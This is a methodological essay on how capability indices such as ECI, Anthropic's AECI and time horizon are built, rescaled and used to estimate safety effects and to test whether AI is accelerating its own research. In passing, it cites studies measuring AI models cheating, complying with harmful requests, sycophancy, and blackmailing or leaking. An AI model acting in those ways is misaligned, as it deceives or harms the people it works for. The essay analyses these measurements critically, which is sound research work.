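Take a model whose benchmark scores are exactly average but whose harmful-compliance rate is 24 points below average. By the outcome equation alone, that rate would suggest a capability of 24/6 = 4 SDs above average. The software weighs this against the benchmarks and the prior in proportion to their precision. With the reliability of 0.8, the benchmarks have a precision of 1/0.25 = 4, the prior has 1, and the outcome has 6²/108 = 0.33. The estimated capability is therefore

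$$\frac{0.33 \times 4}{4 + 1 + 0.33} = 0.25$$

The model's estimated capability is now a quarter of an SD higher because it refuses harmful requests. If its benchmark error had a variance of 1 instead of 0.25, perhaps because few benchmarks cover the model, the estimate would shift by 0.57 SDs.

This is a legitimate use of information if capability is the only thing the outcome shares with the benchmarks. It becomes a problem when there are many outcomes. Suppose an analyst adds ten safety tests to benchmarks A, B and C, and models with more safety training do better on all ten. The single latent variable that best explains all 13 measurements may be closer to safety training than to capability. The software will still label it capability and report a strong effect of "capability" on safety. Structural equation modellers call this interpretational confounding.

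A compromise is to estimate the loadings and error variances from the benchmarks alone, hold them fixed, and then fit the outcome equation while allowing for measurement error in the index. The safety data can still refine an individual model's capability estimate, but they can't change what the index measures. The standard error of the effect should also reflect uncertainty in the fixed loadings and error variances. For studies of a few dozen models, this seems the safest choice. An analyst who prefers a full joint fit should at least compare its loadings with those from the benchmarks alone, because a large difference means that the safety data are changing what the index measures.

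### Pooled and within-developer effects

Even a perfect index leaves open which models to compare. A pooled regression uses all the models together, while a within-developer regression gives each developer its own constant and compares models only with others from the same developer. The two can have opposite signs, as in this invented example:

| Model | Developer | Capability in SDs | Harmful compliance |
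|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | X | -1.5 | 40% |
| X2 | X | -1 | 42% |
| X3 | X | -0.5 | 44% |
| Y1 | Y | 0.5 | 16% |
| Y2 | Y | 1 | 18% |
| Y3 | Y | 1.5 | 20% |

At both developers, harmful compliance *rises* by 4 percentage points per SD. But developer Y's models are more capable and much safer, so the pooled effect is -9.7. The pooled effect is a weighted average of the within-developer effect and the effect between the developers' averages, which is (18 - 42)/2 = -12:

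$$\beta_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\beta_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,\beta_{\text{between}} = \frac{1}{7} \times 4 + \frac{6}{7} \times (-12) = -9.7$$

The weight $w$ is the share of the variance in capability that lies within developers. Changing the unit of the index divides all three effects by the same number and does not change $w$, so no restriction can produce or remove this reversal.

A customer can use the pooled effect to judge whether the more capable models on the market are safer. A developer planning a stronger model would learn more from the within-developer effect, though even that may reflect changes in safety training between releases. *Is Capability a Liability?* warns that ECI rises along with changes in release date, training methods and each provider's alignment practices, so a correlation across model families can't show which of these is responsible.

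Cheating rates differ greatly between developers. In Gray Swan's data, OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates, according to InternetUA. If those models also lead on capability, a regression that pools developers would show a strong negative effect of capability on cheating, even if capability made no difference at either company. Rates also vary widely within a single developer, with Google's models ranging from 8.0% to at least 62.8%. AISI attributes much of the variation in cheating to how developers train their models.

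Wang and colleagues calculated correlations within the six organisations that had at least four models each. The correlations varied in sign, averaging -0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. After adjustment for capability, differences between organisations accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the first outcome and more than half in the second. Some organisations had models that covered only a narrow range of capability, so the within-organisation correlations are subject to range restriction.

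Error in the index also shrinks the estimated within-developer effect most. In the example, the variance of capability is 0.17 within developers and 1.17 overall. With an error variance of 0.25, reliability is 0.4 within developers and 0.82 overall. In a large study with the same spread of capability, the estimated effects would therefore be about +1.6 within developers instead of +4, and about -8.0 overall instead of -9.7. The within-developer effect would then look negligible by comparison.

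Models from one developer are not independent observations. If each developer contributes three models and the unexplained parts of their compliance rates have a correlation of 0.5, an ordinary standard error for a difference between developers is too small by a factor of about 1.4, so a z that should be -1.5 is reported as -2.1. Wang and colleagues therefore also resampled whole developers instead of individual models to calculate uncertainty.

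## Curved rescaling and claims of acceleration

The choice of identification restriction only changes $C$ to $kC + s$, so a gap between two models that is twice as large as another stays twice as large under any restriction. A curved rescaling replaces $C$ with $h(C)$, where $h$ is an increasing function such as the exponential. This keeps the models in the same order but changes their spacing. Three models at 1, 2 and 3 move to 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 under the exponential, so two equal gaps become gaps of 4.7 and 12.7.

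Claims that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down depend on how the scale is spaced. Three models released a year apart show steady progress on the first of these scales and rapid acceleration on the second.

### Where the spacing comes from

The spacing comes from the response curve, the function that the analyst assumes turns capability into an expected score. To see how much freedom this leaves, define $T_m = e^{C_m}$ for each model and $D_j = e^{d_j}$ for each benchmark. The logistic model then becomes

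$$E[y_{mj}] = \frac{T_m^{a_j}}{T_m^{a_j} + D_j^{a_j}}$$

This version has the same number of parameters and makes the same predictions, so benchmark scores cannot be used to choose between $C$ and $T$. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, doubling $T$ doubles the odds of success, which is a reasonable meaning for "twice as capable". But a linear trend in $C$ is an exponential trend in $T$.

If the analyst assumes that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from a shift and a stretch, some curves may fit the data better than others. Ho and colleagues tried replacing their S-shaped logistic curve, or sigmoid, with a clipped line, on which the score stays at 0% for models that are too weak, then rises linearly with capability until it reaches 100%. The two curves fit almost equally well. In cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fit, the sigmoid had an R-squared of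 0.864 and the clipped line 0.868, while the sigmoid did slightly better on AIC, another measure of fit.

A sigmoid and a clipped line space models differently. If four models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a benchmark, a sigmoid makes the three gaps in estimated capability equal, while a clipped line makes them proportional to the score gaps of 23, 15 and 7 points. Using many benchmarks reduces the difference, because most models score near the middle of at least one, where both curves are almost straight. The strongest models are the exception, because few benchmarks are hard enough for them to score near the middle.

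### Steady on one scale, accelerating on another

Ho and colleagues' conversion from capability to time horizon, $\exp(3.69\,C - 4.58)$, is a curved rescaling. They estimated it from about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest, where its R-squared was 0.85. The median R-squared for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was only 0.62. The index and the logarithm of the time horizon therefore carry much the same information on different scales.

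Frontier capability has risen by about 0.55 units a year. Since $\exp(3.69 \times 0.55)$ is 7.6, this corresponds to time horizons that grow 7.6-fold each year, or double about every four months. The table follows such a trend for three years, with GPT-5's capability of 2.65 in the third row:

| Capability | Gain over the year | Time horizon in minutes | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | | 3 | |
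| 2.10 | 0.55 | 24 | 21 |
| 2.65 | 0.55 | 181 | 157 |
| 3.20 | 0.55 | 1,377 | 1,196 |

A newspaper could truthfully report either that progress was steady, using the capability index, or that each year's gain was more than seven times the last, using time horizon. Converting the index to time horizon also magnifies uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the annual capability gain, 0.45 to 0.67, becomes annual growth in time horizon of 5.3 to 11.8 times.

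Curved rescaling can even change which of two advances is larger. The capability index rises by 0.68 units from GPT-4 to o1 and by only 0.14 from o3 to GPT-5, but the time horizon calculated from the formula rises by about 42 minutes for the first advance and about 73 minutes for the second.

The time horizon has the advantage of being measured in minutes of human work, with a zero that has a clear meaning. But this doesn't make it a measure of capability in general. People may need ten times as long for a task that is only moderately harder, so a model with ten times the horizon need not be ten times as capable.

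### Slope ratios

Analysts who look for acceleration often use a slope ratio. They fit one straight line to the trend before a breakpoint and another to the trend after it, then divide the later slope by the earlier one. As with ratios of effects, the unit cancels out, and changing the zero point affects neither slope.

When Ho and colleagues applied this method to frontier models, they found a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, a 1.95-fold acceleration, which is just under the twofold threshold they had set for detection. On a scale that puts the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 20 points apart, the slopes would be about 8.4 and 16.4 points a year, and the ratio would be the same.

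A curved rescaling can produce a bend or remove one. In the table above, the slope ratio between successive years is 1 for capability and 7.6 for time horizon. An analyst could remove the 2024 bend by halving all distances above the capability level where it occurs. Benchmarks that separate only models above that level would fit as well as before, with slopes twice as steep. Only benchmarks that span that level would need a response curve with a kink. The evidence that the bend is real, and not a product of the assumed curve, therefore comes mainly from these benchmarks.

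Ho and colleagues note that their result resembles an earlier finding by Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the time-horizon measure. That finding was that the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, an acceleration of 1.75 times. The two accelerations are comparable because doubling times describe the slope of the logarithm of the time horizon, which is roughly linear in the capability index, whereas the slope of the time horizon in minutes would not be comparable.

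Noise can also be mistaken for acceleration. Ho and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data, where they knew whether progress had accelerated. With moderate noise, it detected a real doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported acceleration in an average of 38% of cases where there was none. This false positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. It is probably high partly because the software chooses the breakpoint and can place it where chance bends the trend most. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for investigation, alongside other evidence.

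### Anthropic's test for AI-driven acceleration

Slope ratios became part of a safety decision in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's capabilities and safety tests, assessed whether the model could automate AI research. Under Anthropic's safety policy, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The concern is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

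Anthropic had relied on a set of research tasks that weaker models failed. Mythos Preview exceeded the top human thresholds on all of them, so they could no longer show that it fell short. Anthropic therefore introduced its own version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and benchmarks link the internal data to the public data, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with ECI scores.

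Anthropic took only its models that advanced the frontier and fitted one straight line to their AECI scores before a breakpoint and another after it. It tried each of the three models before the latest release as the breakpoint, and the slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

An invented example shows why the range is so wide. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year, but the latest model is 5 points above the line. The apparent slope depends on how far back the second line begins:

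| Breakpoint before the latest model | Gain since the breakpoint | Later slope, points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 7.5 | 45 | 3.0 |
| 6 months | 12.5 | 25 | 1.7 |
| 12 months | 20 | 20 | 1.3 |

The same 5-point jump gives all three ratios. There are too few models after the breakpoint to tell a single jump from a lasting change in pace.

The size of the jump also depends on the response curve. Anthropic reports that most of its benchmarks lie below Mythos Preview's level, so much of the evidence comes from scores near the top of the range. On a sigmoid, going from 90% to 95% counts for almost four times as much capability as going from 50% to 55%, while on a clipped line the two gains are equal. Anthropic named the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty and tested how far the ratio changed when it removed groups of benchmarks or models, but it kept the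 same response curve in these tests.

Anthropic intended the slope mainly to rule out acceleration. If capabilities in general are not accelerating, it argued, AI-driven acceleration can't be occurring either. This argument requires the index to have the right spacing, because a scale that compresses differences among the strongest models could make accelerating progress look steady. The twofold threshold also depends on the spacing. If Anthropic measured progress in minutes of time horizon, ordinary exponential growth would exceed the threshold every year.

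In this case the test did not rule acceleration out, so Anthropic had to explain the bend. It gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of progress:

- *Human research explained the identifiable gains.* Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who had made the advances without significant help from the AI models then available. This is the most direct evidence, but Anthropic admits that it is also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the research is confidential.
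- *The slope looks backward.* It reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview, so any AI contribution would have come from earlier models. This also means that the slope can't show that Mythos Preview itself won't accelerate later work.
- *Greater productivity does not translate fully into progress.* Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power. Anthropic put the effect on overall progress below 2 and estimated that reaching 2 would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.
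- *Early reports of major AI contributions shrank on inspection.* In some cases, what had looked like an independent discovery turned out to be competent execution of a person's idea.

The third reason depends heavily on how progress responds to productivity. If progress is proportional to productivity raised to a fixed power, and doubling progress takes a 40-fold gain in productivity, the power is about 0.19 and a fourfold gain makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. With a power of 0.5, a fourfold gain would double the pace and cross the threshold.

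None of the four reasons depends on the scale of AECI, because they concern what caused the bend. The curvature problem is whether the bend is real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The most important factor was its staff's experience that the model was not close to replacing them, especially the more senior staff.

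### The later system cards

Anthropic could use the additional models to distinguish a jump from a lasting acceleration. After a jump, scores should rise at the old rate from a higher level, while after an acceleration they should rise further and further above the old trend.

In May, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 and its predecessor, Opus 4.7, both fell on the trend from before Mythos Preview. Neither changed the slope ratio, which uses frontier models only. Three later cards reported these scores:

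| Card | Model | AECI | 95% interval | Anthropic's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 161.29 | 157.32 to 165.39 | Old slope, shifted up by the Mythos Preview jump |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | Above the old trend, but no further change of slope |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 | Mythos Preview was a one-time jump |

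Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 calls the June result "inconsistent with" compounding acceleration. That claim is too strong for the data. The highest score for any version of Mythos Preview was 158.91. Mythos 5 came out 63 days later and scored 2.38 points higher, a rate of about 14 points a year. At twice that rate, Mythos 5 would have scored about 163.7, which is well inside the interval around its actual score.

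Anthropic is more cautious in the July card. Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above the old trend, but Anthropic called the evidence "not conclusive" and added that its internal measures of AI-assisted research showed no discontinuity when Opus 5 arrived.

By September, Anthropic had enough models to argue that Mythos Preview had raised the whole trend without permanently changing its pace. Three later models were a similar distance above the old line, which favours a jump over a continuing acceleration, although the intervals are wide and the models came out within a few months of one another. In its August risk report, Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment of automated research than in earlier reports, partly because of "early signs of potential acceleration".

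Scores from different cards can't be compared directly, because Anthropic refits the whole index each time. In the September fit, Mythos 5 fell from 161.29 to 159.46 and Opus 5 from 162.1 to 160.73. Mythos 5.1 is 1.25 points more capable than Opus 5 in that fit, but a reader who took each score from its original card would conclude that it was slightly less capable. Anthropic correctly says that such shifts are well within its error bars, but they are as large as the differences between successive models.

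The debate continued with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, gives AECI its own section, after one headed "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Autonomy Threat Model 2 is Anthropic's term for the risk from automated research. The independent evaluator METR (2026) based its assessment on evidence other than AECI, mainly information from Anthropic and a task that involves speeding up the training of a small language model. It judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but this doesn't establish a change in the slope of a general index. METR also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

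### What curvature does to a safety effect

Curved rescaling is less of a problem for estimates of how capability relates to a safety outcome than for claims of acceleration. If expected harmful compliance falls whenever capability rises, it also falls whenever any increasing function of capability rises. The average slope is therefore negative on every such scale, apart from sampling error, and rank correlations stay the same.

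The shape of the effect can change, though. Suppose harmful compliance falls by 12 percentage points per unit of capability on Ho and colleagues' scale. At 0.55 units of progress per year, it falls by 6.6 points a year. The first 6.6-point fall in the earlier table corresponds to a 21-minute increase in time horizon, and the second to a 157-minute increase. From the same data, an analyst using the capability scale might report a constant effect, while one using time horizon might report an effect that fades as models improve.

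If the relation changes direction, the average slope can reverse. Take three models with these invented compliance rates:

| Capability | Time horizon in minutes | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 3 | 30% |
| 2.10 | 24 | 10% |
| 2.65 | 181 | 26% |

A straight line fitted to compliance against capability has a slope of -3.6 percentage points per unit. With time horizon as the predictor, the slope is +2.4 percentage points per 100 minutes. The time-horizon scale puts the two weaker models close together, so the slope depends mostly on the difference between the strongest model and the other two, whose average rate is 20%. Both scales run in the same direction, so reflection does not cause the reversal. An analyst can guard against it by plotting the outcome before fitting a line and by reporting predictions for named models instead of one average slope.

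### Happiness scales and the search for a good y-axis

Researchers who study happiness face the same difficulty. Surveys ask people whether they are, for example, very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. The answers have an order but no known spacing. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) showed that such data rarely determine which of two groups is happier on average. Bond and Lang reversed the standard results in all nine prominent areas of happiness research they examined, using curved rescalings they considered plausible.

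The mathematics carries over directly to AI models. Suppose capability is normally distributed at two developers, with a mean of 2.2 and an SD of 0.1 at developer X, and a mean of 2.1 and an SD of 0.3 at developer Y. X's models are more capable on average. But if we rescale capability to $e^{cC}$, the average at each developer is

$$\exp\left(c\mu + \frac{c^2\sigma^2}{2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the SD of capability. A larger spread now raises the average, because the exponential gives extra weight to the strongest models. Y overtakes X when

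$$c > \frac{2(\mu_X - \mu_Y)}{\sigma_Y^2 - \sigma_X^2} = \frac{2 \times 0.1}{0.09 - 0.01} = 2.5$$

The time-horizon formula has $c = 3.69$, which is more than enough to reverse the averages. The average time horizon is about 37 minutes for X and 44 for Y, although X has the higher average capability. The medians keep their order. If the developers had equal spreads, no exponential rescaling could reverse the averages, and if the spreads differed only slightly, a reversal would require a very strong curve. Whether a reversal is a serious concern therefore depends on how much curvature is plausible.

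A stronger sceptical argument, made in 2026, is that AI capability has no good y-axis at all. The response curve imposes the spacing between scores on an index like the ECI, and even a perfect scale of success on test questions would measure only that success. A model with twice the odds of answering a mathematics question correctly isn't necessarily twice as good at mathematics. A time horizon is a definite quantity, but it also measures performance on test tasks rather than capability in general.

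The argument is persuasive as a warning against asking whether "capability itself" is accelerating, but some statements about pace are still meaningful. "Time horizons double every four months" is a claim about a specific quantity, and data can prove it wrong. Some comparisons of pace don't depend on how far apart the scale places different capability levels. If one developer took 24 months to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's and another took 12, the second covered the same range in half the time, and stretching or bending the scale between those levels doesn't change that.

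## Choice of benchmarks compared with choice of restriction

Converting units can reconcile two results only if both indices measure the same thing. Indices built from different benchmarks may measure different mixtures of skills, in which case their estimated effects on safety can disagree no matter how the units are converted.

### Two skills with opposite effects

Suppose that capability consists of two skills: knowledge, and agentic skill, the ability to carry out long tasks with software tools. Both are in SDs, and their correlation across models is 0.8. Knowledge helps a model recognise harmful requests and agentic skill helps it complete them, so in this invented example

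$$\text{harmful compliance} = \text{constant} - 6 \times \text{knowledge} + 6 \times \text{agentic skill} + \text{error}$$

An analyst who builds the index from knowledge tests alone will estimate an effect of

$$-6 + 6 \times 0.8 = -1.2$$

because a model that is 1 SD higher in knowledge is on average 0.8 SDs higher in agentic skill. With agentic benchmarks alone, the effect is -6 × 0.8 + 6 = +1.2. If we ignore errors in the scores, the effect for an average of both kinds depends on the proportions:

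| Share of knowledge tests in the index | Effect on harmful compliance per SD of the index |
|---|---|
| 100% | -1.2 |
| 75% | -0.62 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 25% | +0.62 |
| 0% | +1.2 |

No multiplier turns 0 into -1.2. Reflection would turn -1.2 into +1.2, but higher values of the index would then mean less knowledge. The disagreement also survives the check with named models. If model Q is 2 SDs above model P in both skills, the knowledge index predicts that Q's compliance rate is 2.4 percentage points lower than P's, and the agentic index predicts that it is 2.4 points higher. (The true difference is zero.)

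Each estimate correctly describes how compliance varies with the index used. The mistake would be to call all of them "the effect of capability".

A regression that includes both skills recovers their effects of -6 and +6, although the correlation between the skills makes the standard errors about 1.7 times as large as they would be for unrelated skills. The estimate from a single index also depends on that correlation. If developers start to specialise and the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the estimated effect of the knowledge index changes from -1.2 to -3, even though the effect of each skill on compliance is unchanged.

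### Dropping, splitting and selecting benchmarks

Ho and colleagues tested how much their estimate of progress depends on the choice of benchmarks. They refitted the index 100 times, each time dropping a random fraction of the benchmarks. The median estimate was 0.54 capability units a year, close to the 0.55 from the full list, and the 95% interval ran from 0.43 to 0.64. The choice of benchmarks therefore changed the estimated pace by up to about a fifth in either direction. Some of that variation may come from the unit, since dropping benchmarks can change how WinoGrande's slope compares with the others. Measuring progress in GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps would remove that part.

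This is good evidence that the pace of progress is robust, but weaker evidence about safety effects. If knowledge and agentic skill improve at the same rate, an index of either will show the same progress, while their effects on harmful compliance still have opposite signs.

Random dropping also tends to preserve the mixture of skills. Suppose 19 of 38 benchmarks measure knowledge, the other 19 measure agentic skill, and an analyst drops 19 of the 38 at random. In about 95% of cases, between 7 and 12 of the remaining 19 will be knowledge tests, and the estimated effect will lie between -0.33 and +0.33. An analyst who saw only this range would not suspect that -1.2 and +1.2 were possible. Removing a whole category of benchmarks is a harsher test. Anthropic did this with AECI, but outsiders can't repeat it because most of the benchmarks are internal.

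The mixture can change even when nobody writes a new question. Suppose an index averages two knowledge tests and two agentic tests, and its effect on harmful compliance is 0. If the publisher of one knowledge test splits it into two equally difficult halves, three of the five benchmarks are now knowledge tests and the effect is -0.25. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their index. It uses each benchmark's average score, so splitting a benchmark in two essentially doubles its weight. MMLU, with about 16,000 questions, counts as one benchmark. Fitting the index to answers to individual questions would help, but these data aren't available for many benchmarks.

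Developers can also influence an index by optimising for particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found a 0.12-unit advantage on benchmarks that developers report, equal to about two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year. They used only benchmarks created since 2024, because the unreported ones tend to be newer and harder, which left 9 reported and 10 unreported benchmarks. To test whether chance could explain the gap, they randomly split the benchmarks into two sets 100 times for each anchor. On average, 22% of these splits produced a gap at least as large. The test is also crude, because a single reported score was enough to classify a benchmark as reported.

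The effect of the advantage on a safety regression depends on whether the advantage varies between models. If every model gains 0.12 units, the zero point moves and the effect of capability stays the same. If only one developer's models gain, and harmful compliance falls by 12 percentage points per unit, the predicted rate for those models will be 1.4 percentage points too low.

### Whether one dimension is enough

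Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI. It reports that the first component, whose weights are all positive, accounts for about half the variance in benchmark scores, so a single number leaves out about half. The second component is borderline significant when compared with components from random data of the same shape, and the rest look like noise. Epoch AI filled in the many missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have made the scores look more alike than they are.

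The share of variance explained by one dimension depends on the benchmarks and models. It was 70.8% for Ren and colleagues' chat models and 79.4% in Zhu's leaderboard data. But an index that explains a high share can still miss what matters for safety. In the two-skill example, the first component is the equal mixture of knowledge and agentic skill. It accounts for 90% of the variance in the skills but has no effect on harmful compliance. The whole effect, 3.8 percentage points per SD, comes from the second component, the difference between the two skills, which accounts for the other 10% of the variance.

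Epoch AI's second component has positive weights on agentic benchmarks such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, and negative weights on tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all Claude models and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". Similarly, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their index scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

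A dimension that separates developers is a particular problem for safety research, because safety training also differs between developers. Suppose developers K and L have equally capable models on average and capability has no effect on harmful compliance, but K's models comply 10 percentage points less often. An index with many agentic benchmarks might place K's models 0.6 SDs above L's, and a pooled regression would then estimate an effect of about -1.4 percentage points per SD. An index with many vision and mathematics tests might place K's models 0.6 SDs below L's, and the estimate would be about +1.4. A within-developer regression removes this bias if the choice of benchmarks shifts the scores of all of a developer's models by the same amount.

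Epoch AI suggests two explanations for why one dimension accounts for benchmark scores as well as it does. A single underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may be working separately on many abilities at once because customers want them all. The second component is some evidence for the latter, though Epoch AI doesn't consider it strong. If that explanation is right, the correlations between skills depend on developers' priorities, and a safety effect estimated from today's models could change when those priorities do.

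Differences between benchmarks also show up when researchers look at what causes high scores. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models on six benchmarks. In their preferred model, each answer depends on a general factor and on a factor specific to the benchmark, which captures whatever general capability doesn't explain. They then estimated how model size and training relate to each factor:

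| | General factor | IFEval (following instructions) | MuSR ("soft" reasoning) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many parameters | +1.05 | -0.08 | +0.04 | +0.07 |
| Instruction tuning | -0.22 | +1.82 | -1.03 | -0.66 |

Model size is related mainly to the general factor. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses, is associated with much better instruction-following (IFEval) but worse soft reasoning (MuSR) than general capability would predict. The IFEval estimate is very stable across the resampled sets of questions, but the MuSR estimate is much less stable. An index that gives IFEval a large weight will partly measure instruction tuning, which could affect whether a model complies with harmful requests.

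The models at the top of a ranking, which safety studies often focus on, are especially sensitive to how the ranking is made. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor, after adjusting for size, training and who submitted the model, the rank correlation with the original leaderboard was 0.86. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the models in the top 1% did.

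Using several skills instead of one reduces this problem but makes identification harder. A 2026 Bayesian extension of the ECI has four skills, which roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It predicts held-out scores better than a one-skill version. However, only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different sets of skills until the researchers added assumptions, such as that new models in a family usually improve on earlier ones.

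A model in which every benchmark can depend on all four skills needs 20 restrictions instead of two, because an analyst can replace any skill with a weighted sum of all four. In the two-skill example, an analyst could use the average of the two skills and their difference instead of knowledge and agentic skill:

$$-6 \times \text{knowledge} + 6 \times \text{agentic skill} = 0 \times \text{average} - 6 \times \text{difference}$$

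Both versions make the same prediction for every model, but an analyst using the second would report that general capability has no effect. The restriction now determines both the units of the coefficients and which skills they describe. Predicted differences between specific models still do not depend on the restriction.

### Swapping one index for another

*Frontier Lag* provides a test with real indices, although its outcome isn't a safety measure. Its authors calculated how far the models tested in academic papers were behind the best model available at the time. They repeated the analysis with Chatbot Arena ratings, available for 64% of the papers, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, available for 55%. The median gap was positive on all three scales and grew over time:

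| Index | Median gap | Annual growth of the gap | Growth as a share of the median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 10.45 | 4.07 | 39% |
| Chatbot Arena | 94.43 | 28.84 | 31% |
| Artificial Analysis | 5.0 | 6.92 | 138% |

The positive gap is weak evidence that the indices agree, because a typical model is almost certain to score below the best one. *Frontier Lag* calls the result nearly tautological. The growth of the gap is a better test, and that growth has the same sign on every scale.

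The last column doesn't depend on the unit or zero point, yet it varies more than fourfold. The Artificial Analysis figure depends partly on an unstable median. Assuming that researchers tested the models 90 days before publication, rather than 180, raises that median from 5 to 11 and lowers the share to 80%. Under the same assumption, the ECI share is 41%, so a twofold difference remains. Differences in the benchmarks, the spacing of the scales and the papers each index covers could all contribute.

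A third result disappeared on the Artificial Analysis index. When a better model from the same family had come out at about the same time as the tested model, the tested model was a median of 12.63 ECI points behind it, but the median difference on the Artificial Analysis index was zero. The ECI difference had to be positive, because a pair of models qualified only if the untested one had a higher ECI.

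The correlation between two indices limits how much a swap can change a safety result. Let $r$ be the correlation between the indices and $a$ the correlation of the safety outcome with the first index. In the same set of models, the outcome's correlation with the second index must lie in the range

$$ar \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-r^2)}$$

The sign can therefore reverse only if $a^2 + r^2 < 1$. Across 53 models, ECI and Chatbot Arena have a rank correlation of 0.918. If two indices agree this closely in a safety study, replacing one with the other can reverse the sign of a rank correlation only if that correlation is weaker than about 0.40. The correlations that Ren and colleagues found for sycophancy (-0.67) and Wang and colleagues found for avoiding blackmail and leaks (-0.44) would both keep their signs, the second only narrowly. The correlation of 0.11 between capability and cheating could easily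 change sign. The indices would probably agree less among frontier models alone, and with $r = 0.7$, any correlation weaker than about 0.71 could reverse.

Changing only the benchmarks' weights usually matters much less. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) discussed their study of safety benchmarks. A reader asked why they had used a principal component instead of a plain average. adamk replied that the component gives more weight to benchmarks that separate models well, but suspected that an average would give very similar qualitative results.

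The twelve benchmarks with the largest weights in Epoch AI's first component have weights between 0.19 and 0.30. If their scores have similar variances and similar positive correlations, an index that weights them equally has a correlation above 0.99 with the original. Switching to equal weights could then reverse the sign of the index's correlation with a safety outcome only if that correlation is weaker than about 0.12.

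### Which choices matter most

These choices can be ranked by how much they can change a safety result after the analyst has converted everything to the same units:

| Choice | What it can change | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Which skills the benchmarks measure | The sign of the effect | From -1.2 to +1.2 in the two-skill example |
| Which published index to use | The relative size of results, and the sign of weak ones | Growth of 31% to 138% of the median gap in *Frontier Lag* |
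| Which benchmarks to drop at random | Mostly the size | 0.43 to 0.64 units of progress a year |
| Equal weights or principal-component weights | Very little | Correlation above 0.99 between the two indices |
| Which restriction sets the scale | Nothing, in a straight-line model without penalties | -12 points between P and Q under every restriction |

The first row comes from an invented example, so it shows what is possible rather than what is typical. The last row agrees with Ho and colleagues' finding that changing the anchor benchmark barely affected their estimates.

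The choice of restriction otherwise matters least, but it matters most when a reader compares published coefficients without converting them. In the running example, it changed the coefficient by a factor of up to 50. A single multiplication corrects that error, but correcting for a skill missing from the benchmarks requires new benchmark data.
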